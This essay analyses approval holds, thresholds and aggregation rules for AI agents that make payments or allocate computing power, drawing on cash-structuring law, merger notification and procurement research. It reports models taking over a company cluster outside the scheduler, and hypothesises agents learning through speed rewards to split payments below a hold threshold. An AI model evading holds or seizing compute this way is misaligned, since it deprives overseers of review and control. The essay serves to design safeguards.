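The AI Futures Project suggests directly controlling how AI companies divide their computing power. Companies would have to use at least 70% of it to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for other research. In its modelling, the group applies these shares once AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Auditors with extensive access would check how each company used its chips.

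Publication is meant to help distinguish safety research from capabilities research. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay the full cost and have to show the results to its competitors. The group would start with a minimum of perhaps 5%, see how well the arrangement worked and then raise the minimum to 25%. The group acknowledges that companies may avoid using their best code in research they have to publish, which could make the research less relevant.

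A company could exploit the customer share by having an outside firm generate training data with the company's models and then buying that data, which would make research look like customer use. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data.

These minimums limit how a company divides its chips but don't require it to announce a move in advance. No law or published proposal appears to require such notice and a wait. The gap matters because a company can make a large change while meeting both minimums. Suppose it has 100,000 chips:

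| Use | Before | After | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 74,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Published safety research | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Capabilities research | 1,000 | 5,000 | None |

Only 4% of the chips have moved, but capabilities research now has five times as many as before. A threshold for advance notice should therefore depend on both the share of all chips that moves and how much the receiving project grows. Without the minimums, the company could give its capabilities researchers all 100,000 chips.

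A notice rule could borrow from timelocks. The company would tell an auditor how many chips it planned to move, for what purpose and for how long. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, would then hold the job for, say, seven days. The chips could keep serving customers in the meantime. The company could move chips away from capabilities research immediately, because outsiders don't need advance notice of a slowdown.

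Changes in customer demand make it harder to hold transfers of computing power. Fewer people use AI models at night, and a company will want to use the spare chips for research until morning. Requiring seven days' notice for each of these transfers would be pointless, so an auditor might approve a regular pattern once and review only departures from it.

A law could instead apply the minimum shares to an average over time, but the longer the averaging period, the longer the company could go without meeting them. If the company had to meet both minimums only on average over a 30-day month, it could devote every chip to capabilities research for a day and a half. Over a year, it could do so for 18 days, possibly long enough for an important training run. If the company had to give advance notice, the auditor would at least know about the run before it began.

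Computing power is used over time, so a mistaken allocation can be stopped partway, whereas a payment is complete in seconds. If a job needs 1,000 chips for 30 days, an auditor who stops it on day three saves 90% of the computing power. For ordinary training runs, a short hold followed by continued checks could therefore work as well as a long hold. A short hold with checks would not be enough for a job that attacks other computers, because it can do its damage in the first hour.

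A hold also fails if the agent can use the chips without going through the scheduler. In OpenAI's July incident, models took over one of the company's computing clusters, so a hold only on jobs that agents request through normal channels would have missed the worst case. The company needs to secure the chips themselves and look for jobs that nobody approved.

### When reviewers get too many requests

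A hold on a large transfer does little good if the person reviewing it isn't paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention. They connect this to older findings that people tend to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and that they rely on quick habits instead of careful thought when a decision becomes routine.

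The amount of material makes this worse, because an agent can produce long records of its reasoning, tool use and exchanges with other agents faster than anybody can read them. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. Much of this evidence comes from programming and from people's accounts of their own work, so it doesn't show how quickly a finance director's attention would decline.

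A firm with too many holds will be tempted to raise the threshold. Suppose the manufacturer has grown, and the number of payments above a threshold halves each time the threshold doubles. If each review takes ten minutes, the figures might look like this:

| Threshold | Payments held per day | Review time per day | Limit on what ten unheld payments can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 dollars | 300 | 50 hours | 100,000 dollars |
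| 50,000 dollars | 60 | 10 hours | 500,000 dollars |
| 100,000 dollars | 30 | 5 hours | 1 million dollars |
| 500,000 dollars | 6 | 1 hour | 5 million dollars |

The firm would need at least six full-time reviewers at the lowest threshold, but one person could finish the reviews at the highest threshold in a morning. The highest threshold also leaves far more room for unreviewed payments. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.3bn in 2025* suggests, without proof, that criminals may already be choosing smaller transactions to avoid banks' defences.

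Even five hours of review a day may be too much for one person to do well. If one held payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a director who reviews 30 a day will see a fraud about once every seven working weeks and approve roughly a thousand good payments in between. Mitchell and colleagues cite an old paradox of automation, that the better a system works, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

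A firm can use several signs of risk to reduce the number of reviews without raising the threshold for every transfer. The director would then have more time for each case. A monthly rent payment of 150,000 dollars to the same landlord probably needs no hold, while 40,000 dollars to a new account might. But each exception gives a way around the hold, so the firm should apply a new hold when the rent or the landlord's account number changes.

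People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view, according to Mitchell and colleagues. The screen could therefore show the director the invoice first and reveal the agent's recommendation after she has made a preliminary choice. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills.

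The firm could test her attention by occasionally adding a made-up fraudulent payment to the queue, much as airport security systems insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If she approved several, the firm would know that it had too many holds or too few reviewers. It should keep the test payments out of the real payment system so that approving one doesn't send money to anyone.

A second AI could also sort the queue and pass only the worrying cases to a person. This could save hours, but the second model may make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both come from the same company. Bengio and colleagues warn that when developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. A firm could check the sorting by sending the director a random sample of the payments the second model marked as safe. With 300 payments a day and a 5% sample, she would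 have 15 to review, which would take two and a half hours.

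## How small transactions get under a threshold

Suppose the manufacturer's agent has to send $1,000,000 to a supplier, and the firm holds every transfer of $100,000 or more. Ten equal transfers would all be held, but eleven of about $90,909 would go out immediately, before the finance director saw any of them.

Software can make the extra transfers with almost no effort, so whether splitting is worthwhile depends mainly on the fee for each transfer, how much trouble the hold would cause, and the chance that somebody notices.

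### What splitting costs

If late payment again costs 5% a year, a one-day hold on the million dollars costs about $137. With a bank fee of $25 per transfer, the ten extra transfers would cost $250, so an employee who only wanted to save the firm money would accept the hold. With a fee of ten cents, they would cost one dollar, and splitting would be cheaper. Working out how to split a payment also takes effort, but a program needs to do that only once and can then split a thousand more payments.

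A lower threshold makes splitting more expensive because the same sum needs more parts. It may also make discovery more likely. If each transfer independently has a chance *q* of attracting attention, the chance that somebody notices at least one of *n* transfers is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1%, a million dollars gives these results:

| Hold applies from | Transfers needed | Extra fees at 10 cents each | Extra fees at $25 each | Chance that somebody notices at least one |
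|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 11 | $1 | $250 | 10% |
| $10,000 | 101 | $10 | $2,500 | 64% |
| $1,000 | 1,001 | $100 | $25,000 | Over 99.9% |

Fees discourage an impatient employee much more than a thief. The employee saves $137 by splitting, while the thief gains a million dollars. Even $25,000 in fees would be 2.5% of that, and the thief can leave the victim to pay them.

The last column overstates the chance of discovery if one program checks every transfer. A program that misses the first payment of $90,909 will probably miss the other ten for the same reason, so the chance stays close to 1%. The formula is more accurate when eleven different clerks each check one payment.

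Public officials face a similar choice when a large purchase requires a more complicated procedure. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, studied Colombia, where the procedure depends on the official's estimate of a contract's value. In 2019, public bodies with small budgets could use the simplest type of auction for contracts of up to $7,112. An official who expected to pay $7,250 could record an estimate of $6,900, which Ivars and Olave Cruz call contract shifting, or could award two contracts of $4,000 each, which is contract splitting. Splitting is illegal in Colombia, but shifting is not.

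In one theoretical model, officials prefer shifting when the limit is low and splitting when it is high. Each additional contract needs its own auction, and under a low limit each part is too small to justify that effort. An AI agent that can make another transfer with almost no effort doesn't have this reason to avoid splitting.

Shifting and splitting also leave different amounts of money at risk. An agent that buys $99,000 of steel instead of $105,000 avoids the hold but spends less. If it splits the $105,000 purchase into two orders, the firm still spends the full amount and nobody reviews the purchase.

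### Deliberate, learned and innocent splitting

Splitting is deliberate when somebody knows the limit and divides a sum to stay below it, as people do when they structure cash transactions. A thief who has taken control of the agent might do this, and so might an employee who finds the hold a nuisance and tells the agent to pay in parts.

One hypothesis is that an AI system might also learn to split payments through ordinary training, without anyone telling it to. Suppose developers train an agent on thousands of practice purchases and reward it for each one it completes the same day. If the agent makes one large payment, the hold delays the purchase and it gets no reward, but if it happens to pay in parts, it finishes on time and is rewarded. Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so the agent could get into the habit of paying in parts even if it had no information about the rule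 or its purpose.

An agent rewarded for speed might learn to split large payments to avoid a hold, even if its instructions never mention avoiding one. Developers could test this by training two copies of the agent on the same purchases, one with the hold and one without. If only the copy trained with the hold learned to split payments, the likely cause would be the hold combined with the reward for speed.

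People also split transactions for reasons unrelated to any rule. Investors who sell a large block of shares often divide it because offering everything at once drives down the price. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, modelled how quickly to sell. In their simplest version, the cost of selling *n* shares in one period of length *τ* is

ε*n* + (*η*/*τ*)*n*²

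Here ε is a fixed cost per share, such as fees and half the gap between buying and selling prices, and *η* measures how strongly fast selling lowers the price. Splitting the sale doesn't change the total of the first term. But the second term grows with the square of the number of shares sold in a period, so selling *X* shares in *N* equal packets, one per period, reduces its total from (*η*/*τ*)*X*² to (*η*/*τ*)*X*²/*N*.

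Suppose every 1,000 shares sold within an hour lower the price of all shares sold in that hour by one cent. Selling 100,000 shares in one hour lowers the price by a dollar and costs the investor $100,000. Selling 10,000 shares an hour for ten hours lowers each hour's price by ten cents and costs $10,000 altogether. The full model also includes fixed costs and any lasting effect on the price.

An investor who sells slowly risks the price falling for other reasons. In the model, an investor who dislikes this risk sells larger packets at first and smaller ones later. The best sizes depend on the market and the investor's caution, not on any regulatory threshold. If a firm raised its hold threshold from $100,000 to $200,000, this investor's packets would stay the same size, but someone splitting sales to avoid the hold could switch to larger ones.

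An agent can bypass the hold even if it has good intentions. If it splits a block into packets that are each worth less than the threshold, it can sell the entire block before a person has considered whether to sell it.

### Contracts just below a limit

Economists look for avoidance by counting transactions on either side of a limit. Normally, the number of contracts changes gradually with their value, so there should be about as many worth $7,200 as $7,000. If officials avoid a limit of $7,112, contracts pile up just below it and leave a gap just above, a pattern called bunching.

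To measure bunching, economists sort contracts into narrow bands by value and estimate how many each band would contain if there were no limit. This estimate is the difficult part. One common method is to draw a smooth curve through the bands farther from the limit and extend it across the limit. The surplus of actual contracts over the estimate below the limit is called the excess mass, and the shortfall above the limit is called the missing mass.

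Ivars and Olave Cruz compared two groups of Colombian public bodies, using data on more than 120,000 national government contracts from 2018 to March 2024. In 2019, bodies with annual budgets just under $30.84 million had a contract limit of $7,112, while those with slightly larger budgets had a limit of $11,430. The two groups were otherwise similar, but only the first had a limit to avoid around $7,112. The number of contracts rose sharply at the limits and dropped immediately above them.

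Suppose the comparison group awards 100 contracts just below $7,112 and 90 just above it, while an equally large group subject to the limit awards 140 and 50. The second group has forty fewer contracts above the limit and forty more below it, which suggests shifting. If it had awarded 180 contracts below the limit instead of 140, it would have eighty extra contracts there and still only forty missing above, which would suggest that officials split each missing contract in two. Real data are messier because officials can also split contracts worth far more than the limit. Ivars and Olave Cruz conclude that shifting was the main method at the lower limit, while splitting seems to have been the main one at the higher limit.

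Time pressure may have contributed. Manipulation at the lower limit was almost twice as common in the last quarter of the year as in the second or third. Ivars and Olave Cruz think officials were trying to spend their budgets before the year ended.

Earlier evidence comes from a Czech reform that let public bodies choose in advance which contractors could compete for contracts below certain new limits. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) found that contracts for construction work and services bunched just below those limits, as did contracts for goods to a lesser extent. Staying below the limit let Czech officials avoid open competition, while Colombian officials gained only a simpler auction, but both advantages were apparently large enough to change what officials did.

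### What bunching cannot prove

Transactions may cluster near a limit even when nobody is avoiding it, because dealmakers and legislators both tend to choose round numbers. In the 2018 online appendix to *Stealth Consolidation*, the economist Thomas Wollmann counted US company mergers around $50 million, the size at which companies have had to notify the government since 2001. He found 293 deals at exactly $50 million but 7 from $49.85 million to just under $49.95 million. He also found 200 deals at $45 million and 142 at $55 million, where no threshold applied. Because of this clustering at round numbers, he did not use the bunching method to study these mergers.

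If contracts start to cluster below a limit only after the government introduces or changes it, an old preference for round numbers is an unlikely cause. A firm could run a similar test on its AI agents by applying a threshold of $100,000 to half of them and $130,000 to the rest. If only the first half made unusually many payments just under $100,000, the threshold would probably be the reason. The firm would still have to look at the agents' instructions and training to find out whether the splitting was deliberate or learned.

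A few buyers can also produce a cluster in combined data. In Italian procurement data, the Forum for Research on Eastern Europe and Emerging Economies (2015) linked much of the apparent manipulation to one large state-owned company, while local governments and smaller central bodies seemed to do much less of it. An average across all buyers would make manipulation look widespread when one organisation might be responsible for most of it.

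Bunching also does not prove that anyone was harmed. At the lower Colombian limit, Ivars and Olave Cruz found no effect on the number of bids or on how often the same contractor won. The government paid less for the contracts whose values officials had reduced. Some rules are too burdensome for the risk of the purchases they cover, and avoiding them can save public money. These findings offer little reassurance about a rule meant to catch rare but very harmful events, because avoidance can be harmless for years before a transaction causes serious harm.

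The method also misses people who split transactions into parts far below a limit. Officials tend to keep the parts large because each contract takes work. Software has less reason to do this, so the lack of a cluster just below $100,000 would be weak evidence that an AI agent wasn't splitting its payments.

### Mergers below the notification threshold

Most small deals are exempt from the US merger waiting period. Until 2001, the exemption covered deals worth less than about $10 million to $15 million. Congress then raised the threshold to $50 million, which let economists observe what companies do when many deals become exempt.

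In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared two groups of deals from before and after the change. The first group was newly exempt deals, which companies had to report before 2001 but not afterwards. The second was deals large enough that companies had to report them throughout. Within each group, he separated mergers between competitors from other mergers, since competitors have more reason to fear an investigation.

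Among the newly exempt deals, Wollmann measured how much mergers between competitors increased relative to other mergers. He then subtracted the same difference for the large deals. The first comparison removes changes that affected all small deals, such as a stronger economy, and the second removes any general trend towards mergers between competitors. This left an increase of about 324 mergers between competitors a year, which he attributes to the higher threshold.

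Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. The government could still challenge these mergers, but it no longer received notice of them. The estimate hardly changed when Wollmann left out deals above $150 million or mergers between software companies, so neither very large mergers nor the software industry explains the result.

This is evidence that companies respond to a threshold, but not that they split deals to get under it, because each company bought a whole business in a deal that was already below the new limit. The study also shows why counting avoided notices can underestimate a threshold's effect, since some companies went ahead with mergers they would not have attempted before, once they expected less scrutiny.

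Companies also seem wary of drawing attention to exempt deals. Law firms warn clients that a public announcement can alert the authorities. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* examines more than 123,000 deals from 1994 to 2011, about 60% of which had no public price. The numbers of deals with and without a public price moved together before 2001, but by 2011 deals without one had risen by nearly 50% relative to the others.

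Wollmann worked out some of the hidden prices from the total that listed companies report spending on acquisitions each year. If a company spent $40 million and made one acquisition, that acquisition must have cost $40 million. Most of the prices he found this way were between about $10 million and $100 million, so the deals were not trivial. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes related research in which mergers between competitors became much less common at the size where companies must tell investors about a deal. Both results suggest that the chance of being noticed affects what companies do, as it does in the example of the eleven transfers.

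None of this shows that the additional mergers harmed customers. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, points out that Wollmann identified competitors by industry codes so broad that two companies with the same code may not compete at all. In 52 of 80 cartel cases from the 1970s, the corresponding industry was at least 100 times larger than the market the cartel affected. Stapp adds that the government blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 afterwards, too few to show whether enforcement had weakened. Companies with nothing to hide might also have bought smaller firms to save the cost of reporting.

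Later research on kidney dialysis answers part of this criticism. Patients need treatment several times a week, so clinics compete mainly with others nearby, and a chain can gain considerable power over a town by buying one clinic. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, exempt dialysis mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and reduced the quality of care. Reporting every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost $10 million and produced roughly $2 billion in benefits. Small deals are especially likely to cause harm in this industry, so these figures don't justify reviewing every small merger.

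### Unreported purchases by technology companies

For *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021), the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to list the transactions they had not reported to the government under the merger law. The list contained 819 transactions, about 16 per company per year, even after the FTC left out many of the smallest transactions and financial investments.

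Of these, 616 were worth at least $1 million and were neither patent purchases nor cases in which a company hired much of another firm's staff:

| Value of the transaction | Number |
|---|---|
| $1 million to $5 million | 145 |
| $5 million to $10 million | 93 |
| $10 million to $25 million | 162 |
| $25 million to $50 million | 84 |
| $50 million to the notification threshold | 38 |
| At or above the threshold | 94 |

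The 94 largest were above the size threshold, but other parts of the law can exempt such deals, for example when a foreign business has few US sales. The remaining 522 were below the threshold. Even if each had cost only the minimum for its band, they would have totaled more than $6.2 billion.

A large total doesn't show that the companies were avoiding review. They may have wanted small start-ups for their products or engineers, and the study has no comparison group to show what they would have bought without a threshold. Its value bands are too wide to show whether deals bunched just below the threshold. The FTC drew no conclusion about where the threshold should be.

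The study also shows that the number of large deals depends on which payments count towards the price. About 79% of the transactions included deferred or conditional payments to founders or important employees. Counting these payments would have put nine more deals above the threshold, while counting the acquired firms' debts would have put three more above it. Similarly, if an AI agent pays $90,000 now and promises another $30,000 next month, the purchase avoids a hold with a $100,000 threshold unless the rule counts both amounts.

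### Streams of small actions by AI agents

AI agents extend the problem beyond payments and mergers because, as Baum and colleagues argue, any long series of minor actions can add up to serious harm. They also distinguish the immediate reasons for an action from the broader plans and values behind it. For instance, a self-driving car may brake and change lanes correctly throughout a journey but still ignore its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

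An agent that makes payments can fail in the same way. A director could reasonably approve any one of its eleven transfers, since each might match a genuine invoice and have a sensible immediate reason, but together they could leave the firm without enough money for Friday's wages. The problem would exist even if the agent had split nothing and the transfers paid eleven separate bills.

Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument and do not measure how often such failures occur. The dialysis mergers offer some support from outside AI, since purchases too small to require notification harmed patients. But the comparison is limited because a dialysis chain needs months or years to buy up the clinics in a region, while the correspondence agent that Baum and colleagues describe handles dozens of items an hour. If its owner checked the results once a week, the agent could have taken thousands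 of actions before she noticed a harmful pattern.

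## Rules that count small transactions together

US banks must report every cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a blackjack debt of $160,000 at a casino in Reno, and a week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. The staff told him they would have to report the cash payment but not a cashier's check. They lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him, and he went from bank to bank buying checks for $9,500 each. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), he and his wife tried to buy one check each at some banks but cancelled when they learned that the bank would have to file a report. He paid off $76,000 of the debt this way. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more checks.

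Adding up the couple's purchases within one bank was enough to stop them. But nobody added up the checks from different banks, so prosecutors had to rely on a law against deliberately splitting transactions.

### Adding up over time

The current rule, published in the online edition of US federal regulations as eCFR's *Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count together. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day, so a shop that deposits $4,000 on each of Saturday, Sunday and Monday is treated as having deposited $12,000 on Monday.

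FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers these rules, defines a bank's business day as a calendar day in its instructions for the report, *Bank Secrecy Act Currency Transaction Report (BSA-CTR)*. A customer can therefore deposit $10,000 on Monday afternoon and $10,000 on Tuesday morning without triggering a report. The Supreme Court mentioned a legal version of the same trick. Taxpayers did not have to report gifts of up to $10,000 per recipient in a calendar year, so many gave $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day.

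A fixed window can let through almost twice the limit around the time it resets. If the manufacturer holds any transfer that would bring the calendar week's total to $100,000 or more, the agent could still send $99,999 just before midnight on Sunday and another $99,999 just after, for a total of $199,998 within two minutes.

A rolling window closes this gap. If transfers over any seven days must total less than $100,000, an agent sending $1,000,000 without a hold still needs eleven transfers of about $90,909, but it has to make them seven days apart, so the last goes out 70 days after the first. Smaller transfers don't shorten this, because the limit applies to their total. In general, sending a sum *S* under a limit *T* takes at least (*n* − 1) × *W* days, where *W* is the length of the window in days and *n* is the smallest whole number greater than *S*/*T*.

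If the rule used calendar weeks, the agent could start on a Sunday and finish on a Monday 64 days later, only six days sooner. The boundary between weeks matters more to a thief who expects the firm to notice the theft on Monday morning.

The legal blog post *24-Hour Rule* describes Canada's version, which adds up transactions within 24 consecutive hours. If that period can start with any payment, payments made just before and just after midnight count together. But if a bank starts the period at the same time every day, customers can still avoid the rule by splitting payments across that time.

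The European Union's merger regulation has a much longer window of two years. If the same buyer and seller split the sale of a business into several deals within that time, it treats them as one deal made on the date of the last. If a company buys a rival's factories in March and its brands the following January, the authority counts both deals together. By then the company has owned the factories for ten months, though an authority can still order it to sell them.

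A firm usually can't make a thief return a payment. Under the seven-day rule, the first $90,909 goes out without review because only the second transfer triggers a hold. The finance director should see both transfers, since the second invoice may look harmless without the first.

### The cost of a longer window

A longer window slows down a patient thief but also catches more ordinary spending:

| Window for a $100,000 limit | Shortest time to send $1,000,000 without a hold | Highest steady spending without a hold |
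|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 days | About $100,000 a day |
| 7 days | 70 days | About $14,000 a day |
| 30 days | 300 days | About $3,300 a day |
| 2 years | 20 years | About $137 a day |

The EU can use a two-year window because the same two companies rarely make several deals with each other. Payments are far more frequent. A firm that makes a legitimate $20,000 payment every working day reaches a total of $100,000 on the fifth day.

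If a review restarts the count, the director has one review every five working days. Otherwise, every payment from the fifth day on needs a hold, because that payment and the four before it total $100,000.

Restarting the count makes sense only if she checks all the payments in the total. Otherwise a thief could take $80,000 on Monday and let a legitimate payment of $20,000 trigger the hold. She would approve the legitimate payment, the count would return to zero, and the thief could take another $80,000 without triggering a hold.

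Banks also complain about unnecessary reports, and US politicians are inclined to help by raising the threshold. ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026) reports that in January a House committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill that would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (Hill, 2026) reports that in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel that the administration was moving towards relaxing the reporting requirements.

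Under the bill, someone with $100,000 in cash could avoid a report by splitting it into four transactions instead of ten. Adjusting the threshold for inflation is easier to defend, because a fixed threshold covers more ordinary transactions as prices rise.

### Adding up over linked parties

An agent with enough accounts can avoid the 70-day wait. If the software keeps a separate seven-day total for each paying account, an agent that can use eleven accounts can send $90,909 from each at once. The million dollars leaves in less than a minute, and no account reaches its limit. To prevent this, the software has to keep a single total for all accounts under common control.

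US banks face the same problem with cash. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) describes a man who deposits $5,000 in his own account and, later that day, $6,000 in his employer's. If the bank knows the same man made both deposits, it must report the total of $11,000, even though the money belongs to different people.

The rule is harder to apply to companies with a common owner. FinCEN tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, but a bank can conclude otherwise from the facts, such as shared staff and a shared address, or one business repeatedly paying the other's expenses. If the bank decides they are not independent, it adds up their transactions from then on. Deposits of $6,000 by one company and $5,000 by the other on the same day would then require a report.

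This approach avoids treating every investor's companies as a single business, but it depends on what the bank knows. FinCEN expects a bank to judge from information it obtains in the ordinary course of business, so an owner who uses separate addresses and keeps the companies' expenses apart may never give the bank a reason to connect them.

CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, a copy of the casino regulation, states that a casino knows whatever its employees learn through their work, including by examining its books and logs. A rule for AI agents could go further and treat a firm as knowing everything in its own payment records, whether or not anyone has read them. A program can search those records in seconds, so the firm would have little excuse for not knowing what they contain.

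US merger law uses a more mechanical test. It generally counts a parent company together with every company it controls, and holding half of a company's voting shares is enough for control. Software could easily apply such a test, but the test creates another threshold that owners can stay below. An owner could hold 49% of the voting shares in each of eleven companies and still have great influence over all of them.

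### Laws against splitting on purpose

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to split cash transactions "for the purpose of evading" reporting requirements. It applies to transactions with one or more financial institutions and sets no time limit between transactions, so it covers schemes that a daily total at a single bank would miss. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, or ten if the splitting accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

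Ratzlaf admitted that he had split his transactions to avoid the reports, but said in his defence that he hadn't known this was illegal. A jury convicted him, but in January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The law then punished only people who violated it "willfully", and the majority concluded that prosecutors had to prove he knew the splitting was unlawful.

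Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, pointed out that people split cash for many reasons. A small business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce her chance of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars. Justice Harry Blackmun replied for the minority that anyone who splits tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a report obviously knows that the law regulates cash, and he thought that knowledge was enough for a conviction.

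According to *Structuring*, a section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, the decision forced them to drop many pending cases because investigators generally hadn't collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law. People already convicted filed a large number of petitions. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence that September, and prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

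Under this version, the business owner who fears an audit is guilty, as the government had conceded in the Ratzlaf case. Another owner who deposits $9,500 twice a week because that is what she has in the till has done nothing wrong, even though the bank's records would look the same for both.

A rule can also count transactions over a longer period when someone splits them up to evade it. Under the US rule reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1010*, travellers must report carrying more than $10,000 in cash across the border in one calendar day. If a traveller spreads the cash over several days to avoid the report, the rule counts those days together. Someone who carries $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday for that purpose is therefore over the limit, while travellers who aren't trying to avoid the report can rely on the daily limit.

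Criminal prosecution comes too late to replace a hold. More than five years passed between Ratzlaf's trip and the Supreme Court's decision. The threat of prison may deter an employee from splitting a payment, but it does not give the finance director a chance to stop the payment.

US merger rules deal with splitting in a way that suits waiting periods better. The authorities disregard any device that companies use to avoid notification, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. If two companies split one merger into three purchases to escape the waiting period, the authorities can treat the purchases as a single merger for which the companies should have waited. Payment software could likewise combine eleven requests that refer to one invoice into a single request for $1,000,000 before any money leaves.

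Under the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, officials may not choose a way of estimating a contract's value with the intention of avoiding the directive. This practice resembles the contract shifting that economists found in Colombia. Officials also may not divide a purchase if this takes it outside the directive, whether or not they intended this, unless they have objective reasons.

### Purpose when software did the splitting

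If an employee tells an agent to split a payment so that nobody reviews it, the employee's purpose is clear. Code that divides payments into parts of $99,000 is also good evidence of the developer's purpose, because staying under the threshold is the only obvious reason to choose that number.

The difficult case is an agent that has learned to split payments because its training rewarded speed. The developer wanted fast payments and may never have thought about holds, and the firm bought an agent that paid its suppliers promptly. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two law professors whom Gardhouse and colleagues cite, describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". If they are right, a court looking for a purpose to evade might find none in the developer, the firm or the agent.

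If the agent keeps a record of its reasoning, a line such as "stay under the limit to avoid review" would be useful evidence. Its absence would prove little, because an agent can follow a learned habit without writing down why. A rule that depended on these records would also give firms a reason to prefer agents that keep fewer of them.

The procurement directive's approach seems better for a hold. The software would add up parts of the same order or invoice without checking why they were split. The firm could avoid the hold by giving a reason for the split that would apply even without a threshold. For example, a contract signed last year might require monthly instalments, or an investor might be selling shares slowly to avoid driving down the price. The firm should have to register that reason in advance, since an agent could easily invent one afterwards.

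The standard for punishment should be stricter than the standard for a hold, because a wrongful conviction could send someone to prison for years, while an unnecessary hold delays the firm by a day. The criminal offence should therefore still require purpose, and prosecutors could look for it in what people did after they learned of the splitting. Suppose a weekly report shows the finance director that the agent has split forty payments. If she leaves the agent running unchanged for six months because it saves her time, she has decided to let the splitting continue, even though she didn't start it.

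### Other ways to count

Time windows and links between accounts both concern the sum of all payments. US merger law instead considers how much of the other company the buyer will own after the purchase, including any shares it bought earlier. Splitting the purchase into ten parts therefore doesn't avoid the rule, even if the buyer spreads them over ten years.

Counting net changes can also prevent false alarms. If an agent moves $50,000 into a savings account every evening and back every morning, the gross flow over five days is $500,000, but the firm still has its money. However, netting payments to one party against receipts from another can hide a theft, because a firm that earns $20,000 a day from customers and loses $20,000 a day to a thief has a steady balance. The software should subtract only money that comes back from the same recipient.

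Net counting works less well for computing power. A company that moves 10,000 chips from customers to research every night and returns them every morning has a net change of zero, even though its researchers have used the chips. For a training run, total chip-hours are a better measure than the number of chips each team has at the end of the day.

Another option is to count by recipient. FinCEN (2013) applies a similar rule to shops and other businesses that receive cash, which must add up multiple payments for the same transaction or related ones. If the firm's $20,000 a day is split equally among ten suppliers, each receives $10,000 in a working week. That is far below the limit, so the false alarms disappear.

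A thief could respond by opening eleven accounts to receive the money. The firm could counter this by treating all recipients it first paid in the last 90 days as one. The second transfer, even if it went to a different account from the first, would bring the combined total to $181,818 and trigger a hold, while payments to long-standing suppliers would continue as usual. A thief who expected this rule could arrange a small payment to each account three months ahead, but that takes planning and gives the firm more time to notice.

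Reviewing a random sample of payments below the threshold doesn't require finding links between them. But if every payment had an equal chance of review, the sample would include many tiny ones that aren't worth the director's time. Auditors often make a payment's chance of selection proportional to its amount instead, as if drawing individual dollars at random from the total and checking the payment each one belonged to.

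If each dollar has an independent chance *p* of selection, the chance that the director reviews at least one part of a sum of *S* dollars is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*S*

This formula does not depend on the number of parts. With *p* at one in 100,000, the chance that $1,000,000 gets through with no review is about one in 22,000, whether the agent sends it in eleven parts or a thousand, in a day or over a year. The firm that pays $20,000 a day would have one review every five working days on average, the same rate as under the seven-day total with a restart.

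However, the selection may come late. The first $100,000 has a 37% chance of going through without review, so a firm still needs a fixed hold for large single payments. The director may also approve the selected payment, because a forged invoice can look genuine. She could judge the payment better if the screen listed the agent's other recent payments to new accounts.

A firm could also replace the cut-off with a delay that grows with the running total. Suppose each request waits one day for every $100,000 the agent has requested in the last seven days, including the new request. A single payment of $1,000,000 would wait ten days. If the agent split it into eleven equal payments and requested them all at once, the first would wait about 22 hours and the last ten days. Splitting still gets some of the money out sooner, but there is no cut-off for the agent to stay below.

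In a week with few other payments, a $5,000 request would wait only 72 minutes. The firm that pays $20,000 a day would wait a full day for each payment from the fifth day on. At 5% annual interest, that delay would cost $2.74 per payment, much less than a review that takes $20 of the director's time. The firm could therefore alert her to every delayed payment but require her approval only when the wait exceeds a day.

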